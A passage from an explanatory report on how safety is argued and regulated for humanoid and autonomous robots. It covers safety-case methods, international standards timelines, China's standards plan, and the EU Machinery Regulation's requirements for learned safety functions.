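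Neither SACE nor AMLAS settles what "safe enough" means. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument addresses this by placing an ethical argument above both. Part of that ethical argument concerns who bears the risk and who benefits. If the hospital robot saves money on porters but puts seated patients' feet at risk, the maker has to justify that distribution, and no group may bear risk without any benefit. Habli and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has to watch its user to work safely, and it controls the curtains and heating, so a design that considers only collisions could leave somebody undressed in front of an open window.

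The BIG argument also includes a part for general-purpose models, which AMLAS wasn't designed for. This matters for humanoids because their makers often start from a large model that someone else trained on data the maker didn't choose. But templates for this part have only begun to appear, and most are about dangerous abilities of language models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They contain little about whether a humanoid's model detects a worker's hand.

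York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy says on its page *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* that organisations in several fields use AMLAS and SACE and that regulators recommend them. This is the developers' own account, but it means both are past the research stage.

### Where regulators ask for safety cases

Outside Britain, regulators have taken up safety cases more selectively. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration requests them from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream, and that ISO 26262 recommends them for cars. In aviation, a survey titled *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) found that two NASA reports favoured them for increasingly autonomous systems, while EASA's guidance on machine learning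 didn't mention them. The survey also found a German application rule for autonomous machinery, VDE-AR-E 2842-61.

The largest step so far came in June 2026, when the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the maker's safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules don't prescribe a single performance figure.

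The forum approved two texts because countries regulate cars under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a second group, which includes the United States, and takes effect only in countries that write it into their own law. The US road safety agency is updating its voluntary guidance. It has listed the safety case as a possible chapter and is taking comments until July 2027, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs.

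Countries are already discussing how to fix the rules. In September, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. A guidance document on structuring the safety case went to the forum's November session, and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for final drafts of the next amendments. The rules apply only to road vehicles, but they set a precedent for robots. Many governments have accepted that an argument someone can examine is a better basis for approving such a complicated machine than a short list of tests.

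### What critics say

The maker pays for the safety case and wants it to succeed, so the people who write it tend to look for evidence in its favour. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years.

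Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can turn into a paper exercise, and blame organisations that adopt the document without the way of thinking behind it. They are probably right, but this doesn't help a regulator, who can inspect a document much more easily than a way of thinking. It is more practical to demand that the maker list the reasons to doubt each claim, and to pay someone to look for flaws in the argument. In the hospital example, the third column of the table would have led an assessor to the bandaged feet.

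This remedy depends on good assessors, and there may not be enough of them. An assessor of the foot detector has to understand machine learning, safety engineering and how hospitals work. If each of AMLAS's 34 pieces of evidence took a day to review, assessing a single component would take almost seven working weeks. The maker also knows far more about the robot than the assessor does, and often chooses and pays the assessor. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases* records the related objection that safety cases work only where the regulator's culture is strong.

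Accreditation and shared argument patterns help, because an assessor who has seen the same pattern many times knows where it usually fails, but they don't solve the problem of access. In a paper on approving an automated driving system separately from the car, Britain warned that a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle maker and that legal responsibility could become unclear. A humanoid maker that buys its control model from an AI company would face the same problems, and so would its assessor.

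Another objection is that nobody can say how much confidence a whole argument deserves. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure of each of the hospital robot's four claims. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all four claims hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. If the doubts overlap completely, it is 95 percent, and in the worst case it is 80 percent. With ten claims the range widens to between 50 and 95 percent, and the assessor's 95 percent for each claim was itself a guess. Some engineers therefore prefer not to calculate a total. They argue in words why each important step deserves trust, which is the purpose of SACE's confidence arguments. This avoids false precision, but two assessors can read the same argument and disagree.

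The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has shown that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who have spent much of their careers on safety cases, accept that organisations adopt them because they look sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Good evidence would be hard to get because serious accidents are rare. Industries also usually adopted safety cases straight after a disaster, along with new regulators and higher spending, so a later fall in accidents has several possible causes. The effect of fixed tests on accidents may be equally uncertain, but a buyer can at least compare two robots that were given the same test. Where a fixed test covers a hazard, the maker should use it and cite the result in the safety case, because the argument is mainly worth the effort for hazards that no test covers.

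### When the software changes

The hospital robot's 3,000 trials tested one version of its foot detector. If the developers retrain the detector, the new version has different parameters and is untested. With hand-written code, an engineer who changes the route planner can usually show that the braking code is untouched. But training the detector to recognise bandages could make it slightly worse at recognising shoes, and nobody can rule this out by reading the changed parameters.

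Repeating all the safety work after each update would be safe but slow, so engineers use change-impact analysis. They trace which claims depend on the changed part and collect new evidence only for those. They can do this because the maker has already linked claims to evidence in the safety case, which is one of the more practical reasons for having one.

| Change | Claims it affects | New evidence |
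|---|---|---|
| A different brake supplier | Stopping for people who stand or walk | Failure data for the new brakes, and new stopping tests |
| A retrained foot detector | Stopping for feet | The 3,000 trials again |
| Deliveries during visiting hours | Stopping for feet | A new count of how often the robot meets a foot |
| A children's ward on the route | All four | New observation, workshops, drills and trials with child-sized dummies |

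The software doesn't change in the last two rows. If the robot encountered five feet a week instead of one, the detector would work as well as before, but accidents would be five times as frequent. An analysis that starts from a list of code changes would miss the increase.

Change-impact analysis is long-established and works well for robots with separate modules. It helps little when a robot runs on one large model, because almost every claim depends on that model, so the assessor has to start again after any retraining. In October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked the UN's working group on automated driving to consider whether cars need specific requirements when a single AI model does the whole driving task, from perception to decision.

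### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also approve a range of changes in advance. American law has allowed this for medical devices since the end of 2022. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes, their expected effects and the tests each change must pass. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release changes that stay within it without a new application.

A plan for the hospital robot might let the developers retrain the foot detector on new pictures from the same hospital, provided that the new version passes 3,000 fresh trials without a miss. They couldn't use the plan to raise the robot's speed or add a ward. The arrangement suits frequent small improvements, but each new submission is another chance for an inadequate detector to pass. A detector that misses 1 foot in 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developers submitted 20 such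 versions over two years, the chance that at least one passed would be about 64 percent. Doubling the trials to about 6,000 for each version would reduce that chance to roughly 5 percent.

Carmakers already work under a looser form of advance approval. Under UN Regulation No. 156, authorities examine how a maker manages software updates in general. In October the Netherlands proposed adding an "AI management system", which would cover a maker's data, training, testing and change control. One stated aim is to avoid repeating approval for each model update. This would save a lot of work, but a well-run process can still produce a bad model, so it would be risky to drop tests of the finished model for anything that could kill someone. The Dutch idea is still a proposal, and a robot maker in Europe would also have to work out whether a retrained machine still legally counts as the same product.

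### Safety cases that follow the robot

SACE covers only work done before a robot goes into service, but much of what could prove a safety case wrong happens afterwards. In a dynamic safety case, the maker links measurements from the working robot to the claims they test. For example, the hospital robot's case assumes that the robot encounters one outstretched foot a week. If it logs five in a week, software flags the related claim, and the maker has to respond before anyone gets hurt.

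The robot can count how often it stops for a foot, but not how often it fails to detect one. Habli and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with monitoring image classifiers during operation, since nobody supplies the right answers for comparison. To count the misses, the maker would need an independent source, such as staff reports or a person who reviews a sample of the video.

Researchers are therefore looking for warning signs that appear before an accident. Work that the European Commission presented to the UN group tested several of these signs on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best was the distance to the vehicle ahead, with a score of 0.883. This means that, given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the measure ranks the crash as riskier about 88 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The measure is useful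 for choosing which recordings to examine, but it is too weak to serve as an alarm, because normal driving is so much more common than crashing that almost all the alarms would be false.

In countries that apply the UN rules, makers of driverless cars will soon have a legal duty to monitor them in service. Safety cases that update themselves are still mostly research. *ACCESS* (2024) presents a method for developing a system around an evolving assurance case, with some checks done while the system is running, and applies it to an autonomous underwater vehicle. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, includes a template for arguing that a system will stay safe as it adapts and as future changes are made.

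### Permission that grows and shrinks

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the certificate as well as the argument. A regulator would keep a list of which uses are permitted in which contexts and revise it as evidence came in, rather than decide once whether a system is acceptable.

They divide the testing into three phases. In early-phase testing, designers build models of the system and try it in a laboratory, while it is still easy to change. In transitional testing, the system runs in the real world under close control, for instance on a large industrial estate, and testers seek out situations in which it might fail. In confirmatory testing, the system does real work within its permitted pairs while its makers watch for failures, and for cases where it works as designed but users turn out to want something else. A bad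 result at any point can send the system back to an earlier phase.

In one example, a drone and a ground robot deliver parcels in the same area. The drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection, and must land where it is if the connection drops. The danger is that it could land on the ground robot. Concrete buildings weaken the signal in a city, so the same drone with the same software is more dangerous there than in a suburb, where the signal is good.

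The designers describe the flight as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to various outcomes with stated probabilities, but they leave some probabilities open as parameters. Some invented numbers show what this gains. Suppose a flight crosses 20 blocks, the drone loses its connection in each block with probability p, and the ground robot is underneath in 5 percent of forced landings. The chance of an accident on one flight is then

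0.05 × (1 − (1 − p)²⁰)

The formula gives about 1 in 1,000 for the suburb, where p is 0.1 percent, and about 1 in 60 for the city, where p is 2 percent. If the regulator accepts 1 in 500, only the suburb goes on the list. The formula also gives the highest acceptable p, about 0.2 percent, so the company knows what to measure before it asks to fly in another district. The company can instead change the design. Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest landing the drone in prescribed zones on roofs, where it can't meet the ground robot.

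They compare their scheme with the way the FDA approves drugs, first for restricted uses and then more widely, and they call this an existence proof that dynamic certification can work. The comparison supports widening permission step by step, but it is weaker for software, because a drug stays the same molecule throughout its trials, while a robot's model may have changed several times. Each permitted pair would need the software version as a third part, which would increase the number of entries to justify.

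Later work has extended the proposal without putting it into practice. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a process that ends and then restarts whenever the surroundings change, and *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) applies it to AI systems with bodies, including robots. The closest system in use is California's permits for driverless cars. The state issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public, and it can withdraw them. In October 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the state suspended the company's driverless permits but let it continue testing with a safety driver.

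## How robot standards are written and why they come late

A manufacturer writing a safety case for a humanoid has to answer questions that a type C standard would normally settle, such as how reliably the robot must stay upright during a stop. ISO is working on such a standard for robots that must balance to stay upright. The project began only after companies had started using humanoids commercially in warehouses, and it will probably not finish before 2028.

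### From proposal to published standard

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Its committee for robots is ISO/TC 299. On each committee, participating members commit to voting and contributing, while observers only follow the work. Working groups draft the standards. Companies have no vote, but many of the experts whom national bodies send to these groups are company engineers.

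Since 5 October 2026, ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, have worked under a single set of procedures, which Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, announced to the committees. The rulebook, ISO/IEC (2026), divides a project into these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to pass | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Participating members vote on whether to start | Two thirds of those voting, and four or five countries that offer experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair agrees |
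| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | Consensus in the group | No fixed length |
| Committee | Countries comment on a committee draft | Consensus, as judged by the chair | 8 to 16 weeks per draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote on the draft | Two thirds of participating members in favour, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | The same majorities | 6 weeks |
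| Publication | ISO corrects errors and issues the standard | No vote | Up to 6 weeks |

A draft can fail even when more than two thirds of the participating countries that vote support it, because votes against can't exceed a quarter of the total. If 20 participating countries vote and nobody else does, for example, a draft with 14 votes in favour and six against fails. Abstentions aren't counted, and neither are votes against submitted without technical reasons.

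Consensus means general agreement, without sustained opposition on important points from any important group with an interest in the standard. Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto, and the chair decides whether their opposition is serious enough to hold up the draft.

At their usual lengths, the ballots and the committee consultation take 38 weeks. The rules also allow up to 54 weeks for compiling comments, preparing texts and publishing. A three-year project that uses all this time has about 15 months left to write the draft and settle disagreements. A committee can skip the committee stage, and also the approval vote if the enquiry draft passes and needs no technical changes. The votes then take as little as 20 weeks.

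ISO cancels a project that hasn't reached the approval stage within 36 months, although the committee can get one extension of up to a year.

### A standard for robots that balance

The proposal for ISO 25785-1 reached national bodies in early 2025, and the British trade association MTA invited comments until 12 April. According to MTA's notice, none of three existing standards fully covered balancing robots in industry. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes them. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in industry. According to the proposal, companies were already using such machines.

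Comments on a working draft closed on 21 June 2025. ISO registered a committee draft in May 2026, and by June it was out for consultation. Even a consultation of the maximum length would have ended by about the start of October. The working group then has to deal with the comments before the enquiry vote.

ISO had announced no publication date by September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). The best available estimate is mid-2028, based on an article by Novanta, a component maker with a seat in the working group. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline.

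That estimate is consistent with ISO's rules. If the countries agree on the present draft and every later step takes as long as the rules allow, ISO would publish the standard in about February 2028. A second committee draft would use up most of the remaining months. Koetsier reports that Agility's Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so its first customers will probably have it before the standard is published.

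The standard will cover bipeds, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels, but only in an "industrial environment", which ISO defines as a workplace that bars or restricts public access. It would cover a humanoid in a supermarket's stockroom, but not the same humanoid filling shelves among customers or working in a home.

The scope also leaves out:

- robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, and robots that people ride or wear;
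- road vehicles, flying and underwater robots, and floor cleaners;
- the hazards of severe conditions, including freezers, and of work underground, on vertical surfaces, in nuclear plants or in explosive atmospheres;
- special hygiene requirements, radiation, and dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal.

A frozen-food warehouse could therefore buy a humanoid that meets the standard and still have to work out for itself how the cold affects the robot's joints, battery and grip on the floor. A second part, on installing such robots for a particular application, is a separate project.

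### How long earlier robots waited

Throughout the history of robotics, international standards have come after the robots they cover. In the table, "by" means that work was under way in that year and may have started earlier.

| Robots and standard | First commercial use | Work on the standard began | First published | Revised | Gap from use to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trucks (ISO 3691-4) | 1954 | By 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 66 years |
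| Industrial arms (ISO 10218) | 1961 | By 1991 | 1992 | 2006, 2011, 2025 | 31 years |
| Service robots (ISO 13482) | About 1990 | About 2006 | 2014 | Since 2021, unfinished | About 24 years |
| Collaborative arms (ISO/TS 15066) | 2008 | By 2011 | 2016 | Absorbed into ISO 10218 in 2025 | 7 years |
| Humanoids (ISO 25785-1) | 2024 | 2025 | Expected 2028 | | About 4 years |

First use here means the first known regular work for a paying customer, which excludes laboratory robots and demonstrations. A South Carolina freight company used a driverless tow tractor in 1954. General Motors installed the Unimate arm in New Jersey in 1961. Danbury Hospital in Connecticut began using the courier robot HelpMate around 1990, and Linatex, a Danish plastics supplier, bought the first arm sold by Universal Robots at the end of 2008. The date used for humanoids is June 2024, when Agility contracted to supply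 Digit to a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO.

Some of these choices change the result a lot. Dating service robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 would halve their gap to 12 years. The table includes only international standards, but the United States had a national safety standard for industrial arms in 1986 and Europe had one for driverless trucks in 1997. Including those would shorten the two longest gaps to 25 and 43 years.

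With either set of dates, the gap has become much shorter, partly because ISO now has a robot committee and a stock of general machinery standards to build on. But the number of people exposed during the gap also depends on how quickly the robots spread. A Chinese government programme launched in June 2026 aims for the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 by the end of the year, well before ISO 25785-1 is due.

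### How much of the delay is procedure

Reaching consensus accounts for about three years of the expected four-year delay for humanoids, and at least four years of the seven-year delay for collaborative arms. The older delays arose mainly because work on the standards started late. Work on ISO 13482 took about eight years of a 24-year delay. Even if the first edition of ISO 10218 had taken a decade to write, industrial arms would have been in use for two decades before work on it began.

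The procedure can also move faster than it has for ISO 25785-1, the balancing standard. ISO/TC 299 is writing another standard on how to plan, document and retire the datasets used to train humanoids. That project started on 9 January 2026, according to DIN's *Humanoid robot datasets*, and a committee draft was out for consultation by 30 June. ISO 25785-1 took about 11 months just to get from the end of comments on its working draft to a registered committee draft. Both projects have the same committee and rules, so the dataset standard has probably moved faster because of its subject, since engineers can agree on how to document a dataset without deciding how often a robot may fall.

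The revision of ISO 13482 shows how a project can fall behind schedule near the end. It began on 15 November 2021, according to DIN's *Robotics*. The enquiry vote closed on 19 November 2024, and the final text was ready for approval 35 weeks later, on 24 July 2025. The current rules allow 16 weeks for that step. They then allow 12 weeks to send out the final draft, 6 for the vote and 6 to publish, so the new edition would have been due by early January 2026. In June, ISO still listed the text at the start of the approval stage, and Le Fil Robotique reported in September that it had not been published. A similar delay would push publication of ISO 25785-1 into 2029.

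### Waiting for injuries and field experience

A committee that wants to limit the force of a collision, or the rate of falls, needs evidence about which limits protect people, and some of that evidence comes only from robots at work. The clearest example is ISO 13482, first published in 2014. BSI's *ISO/PWI 13482*, the proposal to revise it, explains that the service robot market was then at an early stage, with little experience of real applications. The first edition therefore paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot, and some of its requirements assumed components that manufacturers couldn't readily buy. The revision draws on what several makers learned while getting robots certified under the first edition.

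A lack of data can't explain why the standard for industrial robot arms came so late, though. In January 1979 an industrial robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan. Such robots had been in use for 18 years by then, and the international standard came 13 years later.

Some of the evidence can come from experiments instead of accidents. For collaborative arms, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a device against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers until the pressure became painful. The limits in ISO/TS 15066 draw on those measurements. Testing a falling humanoid on volunteers would be too dangerous, but laboratories can drop one on a crash-test dummy to estimate the injury.

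It is harder to find out how often humanoids fall in ordinary work without deploying them. Robots can't work near people without a standard, but they can work behind barriers, and the committee can use data from that work to write a good standard. A robot that falls inside an enclosure provides the same data as one that falls in an aisle, without hurting anyone. Agility's 65,000 operating hours could give the working group a useful estimate if the company shared the number of falls and their causes.

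Published research fills little of the gap. Sárosi reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that standardisation was among the less common subjects, along with cybersecurity and ethical and social questions. Sárosi also found that the use of key safety standards in current research lags behind advances in the technology. This suggests that a working group will find many papers on avoiding collisions but few that turn such results into limits or tests it could adopt. The lag is in researchers' use of standards, so it doesn't measure how slow the standards bodies are.

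### One robot, several standards

Each Type C standard covers a particular kind of machine, but the makers of humanoids hope to sell one machine for many kinds of work. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards suit static, isolated machines and that humanoids working among people exceed their scope. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, each of the three older standards covers some aspect of a humanoid, such as its arms, its movement around a factory or its contact with people, but none covers the whole.

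This explains why humanoids needed a new standard, but it didn't delay work on one by much, since the proposal came less than a year after the GXO contract. The explanation fits mobile robots in general better. Warehouses have used mobile robots for many years, but the ones that don't count as industrial trucks still have no international type C standard of their own. A standard for them, ISO 26058-1, was a working draft when comments closed in December 2025. It excludes balancing robots, so a maker that sells the same upper body on legs and on a stable wheeled base will have to follow two different standards.

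The committee has recognised the problem and plans a general standard, ISO 25874, that would set safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. Comments on its working draft closed on 4 January 2026. New standards projects could reuse these requirements for matters such as stopping or speed limits instead of starting again. But the planned scope excludes industrial robots covered by ISO 10218 and service robots covered by ISO 13482, so for now the standard would cover robots that fall between the existing categories without replacing those categories.

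### No agreed test for noticing a person

A tester checks a light curtain by moving a rod of a specified diameter through the beams to see whether the curtain detects it everywhere. Two laboratories can repeat the test and get the same result. No equivalent test exists for learned software that recognises people. A committee would have to decide which people, postures, clothes and lighting to include, how many trials to run and how many misses to allow. It would also have to stop developers from training their software on the test.

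Even simpler robot functions are only now getting standard tests. In October 2025, *ISO IEC ITU coordination* listed a new proposal for testing soft robot covers that absorb shocks and detect contact. A standard for measuring how well legged robots walk reached its final text in February 2026, but ISO says it isn't meant for verifying safety requirements.

A lack of tests did little to cause the older gaps, because fences and bumpers protect people without recognising them. Missing tests needn't delay ISO 25785-1 either. Novanta reports that the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let makers choose the technical means. The group could require a robot to detect people at a given performance level without specifying how to prove it. That would help the group publish on time and keep the standard valid as the software changes, but the maker and the assessor would still have to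 decide what counts as proof.

### Who has the knowledge

The people who know most about how humanoids fail work for the companies that make them. These companies have good reasons to keep their records of falls and missed detections private. The records are expensive to collect and useful to competitors, and they could embarrass the companies in front of customers.

Companies also have reasons to join the drafting. Novanta says participants learn early where the market and regulators are heading, and get a chance to shape the text. According to Le Fil Robotique, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has urged American politicians to prefer voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation, pointing to work already under way at ISO and ASTM. The outlet notes that this would let Agility influence safety rules before they are fixed in regulation.

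None of this shows that a company has delayed or weakened the standard. If anything, the table suggests that commercial interest makes work on a standard start sooner. Humanoids have the shortest gap, and their makers badly want a standard because it would help them persuade cautious customers and insurers. Commercial interest poses a greater risk to the standard's content than to its timing. A large maker could push for a stopping time that its own robot already achieves, or for a test that suits its sensors, and defend either on technical grounds.

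ISO's voting rules make it harder for one company to steer a standard, since it would have to win over many countries. The protection is weaker in the working group, where a handful of people settle the details and later voters see only the result. A project can start with experts from just five countries, or four on a small committee. It would help if companies had to give the group anonymised failure data, as airlines already do in some safety programmes, but ISO's procedures do not require this.

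### The case for waiting

An early standard can do harm. If ISO had written rules for humanoids ten years ago by copying the emergency stop from ordinary machines, every humanoid would have had to fall when somebody pressed the button. A manufacturer with a better idea, such as having the robot kneel first, would have had to argue against the standard. ISO 13482 is a real but milder case. ISO published it before the market had taken shape, and correcting it has already taken almost five years.

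Waiting also lets designs compete. In 2026, makers are still trying legs and wheels, soft and rigid bodies, and cameras on the robot and on the ceiling, so a committee that chose among them now would be guessing.

This is a good argument against detailed rules but a weak one against publishing anything, because ISO has two kinds of document for subjects that aren't ready for a full standard. Both go through an eight-week ballot. A Technical Specification needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members voting, while a Publicly Available Specification, meant for urgent needs, requires only a simple majority. A Publicly Available Specification lasts at most six years before the committee must convert it or let it lapse. Competing specifications are allowed, so publishing one maker's preferred approach need not shut out another's.

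ISO/TS 15066 shows that an interim document can work. Factories used its force limits for nine years before ISO moved them into ISO 10218. ISO/TC 299 could have published its working draft on balancing robots in the same way and revised it as data on falls came in. An interim text would have carried less authority and left experts less time for other documents. But it would have given buyers in 2026 a common list of hazards and requirements to check a humanoid against. The rules also support this approach. If a project is likely to finish so late that the market adopts another solution, the committee should cancel it or turn it into a different kind of document.

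### China's hundred standards

In August 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). More than 200 companies are supposed to promote and apply them. If the deadline is the end of 2028, China would have to finish one standard about every eight or nine days. The draft counts more than 100 humanoid standards already in development or early study in China and abroad, so China has existing work to build on.

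Only some of the hundred would be safety standards. The plan also covers vocabulary, connections between parts, identification codes, ways to grade what a robot can do, and requirements for particular kinds of work. One project the ministry proposed in June would set technical requirements for humanoids that inspect electrical substations, where wheeled robots can't reach about 30 percent of the inspection points. *我国拟制定标准推动人形机器人走进更多场景* (Zhou, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes the lack of standards as a bottleneck for using humanoids in substations on a large scale. Another project proposed that month would measure how well humanoids do their jobs in appliance factories, which would help buyers but reveal little about safety.

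Public comment on the overall plan closed on 23 September. On 2 December, MIIT proposed nine mandatory national standards, including one on electrical safety and one on mechanical safety. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that a third, on ethical design, would require a humanoid to keep reminding people that it is a robot, ask before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. The standard would also forbid makers from designing robots that encourage emotional dependence.

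These nine are still proposals to start work, equivalent to ISO's first ballot. The public has seven days to comment, from 3 to 9 December, while ISO gives its members eight to twelve weeks at this stage. China can also save time because a ministry can settle disputes that an international committee would have to negotiate, but it can't shorten the time needed to learn how often humanoids fall or fail to notice someone. Mistakes would also be more serious in a mandatory standard, because makers have much less room to justify a different solution than they do under a voluntary ISO standard.

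## What the law requires while standards are missing

Neither the EU nor the United States requires makers of humanoids to wait for a standard before selling them. In the EU, the maker has to show that the robot is safe before selling it. American law puts most of the duty on employers, and otherwise applies mainly after a product has turned out to be dangerous.

### Europe's Machinery Regulation

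*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Which law applies depends on when the maker first supplies each individual robot, so two identical humanoids supplied a week apart could fall under different laws.

The regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply whether or not a standard describes how to meet them, and several are hard for a walking robot to meet.

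| Requirement | Consequence for a walking humanoid |
|---|---|
| Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard | A robot that falls when its battery fails has no obvious way to comply |
| An emergency stop must work as fast as possible without adding risks, and may trigger protective movements | Kneeling before the power goes off could qualify |
| After a normal stop, the motors must lose power; if the work requires power to stay on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stop | A balanced stand fits only the second case |
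| An autonomous mobile machine must work in a protected enclosure, detect people, animals and obstacles, or both | Without a fence, the maker depends on detection |
| A self-evolving control system must stay within its defined task and movement space | The maker has to define the task of a general-purpose robot |

If the state of the art puts one of the regulation's objectives out of reach, the maker only has to come as close to it as possible. But the regulation doesn't specify which machines to compare when judging the state of the art. Falling when the power fails may be unavoidable for walking robots, but not for machines that carry boxes across a flat floor, because those can use a wheeled base that stays upright. An authority that compared all box-carrying machines could ask why the job needs legs, and a maker whose robot never leaves flat floors would have no good answer.

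### Which robots need an outside assessor

Most makers assess their own machines. Only machines in the categories listed in the regulation's first annex may need assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. Hand-fed circular saws, for example, need it unless the maker follows harmonised standards (European standards that the EU has officially listed) for all the relevant requirements. Humanoids aren't on the list, and makers of walking robots assess their own products even though no harmonised standard for walking robots exists.

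Machine learning is the exception, because a notified body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The rule also covers such systems when the maker builds them into the robot. The European Union justifies this in the regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, by citing the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

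The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", as Cristal Standards (2025) points out, so it's unclear whether a humanoid's person detector needs an outside assessor. The detector typically learns during development and is then frozen. It needs no outside assessor if "self-evolving" covers only software that keeps learning after delivery, but it needs one if the term covers any safety function developed through training.

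The recitals support both readings. They exempt software that can't learn or evolve and is programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, which favours the narrow reading. But nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense, and the network is as opaque and dependent on its data as one that is still learning. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better. A maker that relies on the narrow reading saves time and money, but an authority may later disagree and order the robots off the market.

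Official guidance wouldn't be binding, but it could settle the matter in practice. The European Commission has so far published only four chapters of its guide, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished in November 2026, about ten weeks before the regulation applies.

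Even when the law requires a notified body to assess a robot, the body examines only part of it. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, limits the assessment to the embedded learning system. An assessor could therefore approve a humanoid's person detector without checking whether the robot stays upright when the detector triggers a stop. If a safe stop depends on balancing software that is also a neural network, the maker would have only a weak argument that balancing is part of ordinary operation and not a safety function.

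The Commission can add humanoids to the list only after finding that they present a serious potential risk, taking into account accident data for at least the preceding four years. A lack of harmonised standards, or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology, would then justify compulsory outside assessment. Humanoids meet both of these further conditions, but they haven't been in commercial use long enough to provide four years of European accident data.

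### Proving safety without a standard

If a maker follows a harmonised standard, its machine gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. Without a standard, the maker has to show that the machine meets the requirements in a technical file containing the risk assessment, the chosen solutions and the evidence that they work. A safety case is a sensible way to organise this argument. The maker has to keep the file for at least ten years.

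Authorities can ask for the file, including source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. This power is less useful for a learned controller, because the regulation defines source code as something people can understand, and nobody can read a safety rule in a network's parameters.

Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers at Taylor Wessing, advise makers to base the risk assessment on current technical standards when there is no harmonised standard, and to consider the state of science to limit their liability. For a humanoid, that would include research on emergency stops that fail. A maker that overlooked published evidence of such failures would have a weaker defence against liability claims after an accident.

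Existing standards will cover some of the gap, but less than they did under the old directive. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, describes a review of about 670 standards. The Commission plans to list them again with restrictions where they don't cover new requirements, particularly on AI. France objected that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on risk assessment, would allow alternatives to physical guards where the regulation requires guards.

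The Commission can write "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or produced something unsuitable. It must also expect no suitable standard within a reasonable period. The Commission requested machinery standards in January 2025, according to its *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). Under the recitals, the Commission should consider whether a delay is due to technical complexity before it writes common specifications. The delay for balancing robots is largely due to technical complexity, so common specifications are least likely to help the makers of these robots, who need them most.

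### When a changed robot becomes a new product

A robot that changes after sale may need a new assessment. The regulation calls a change a substantial modification if it meets all of these conditions:

- somebody makes it, physically or digitally, after the robot has been sold or put into service;
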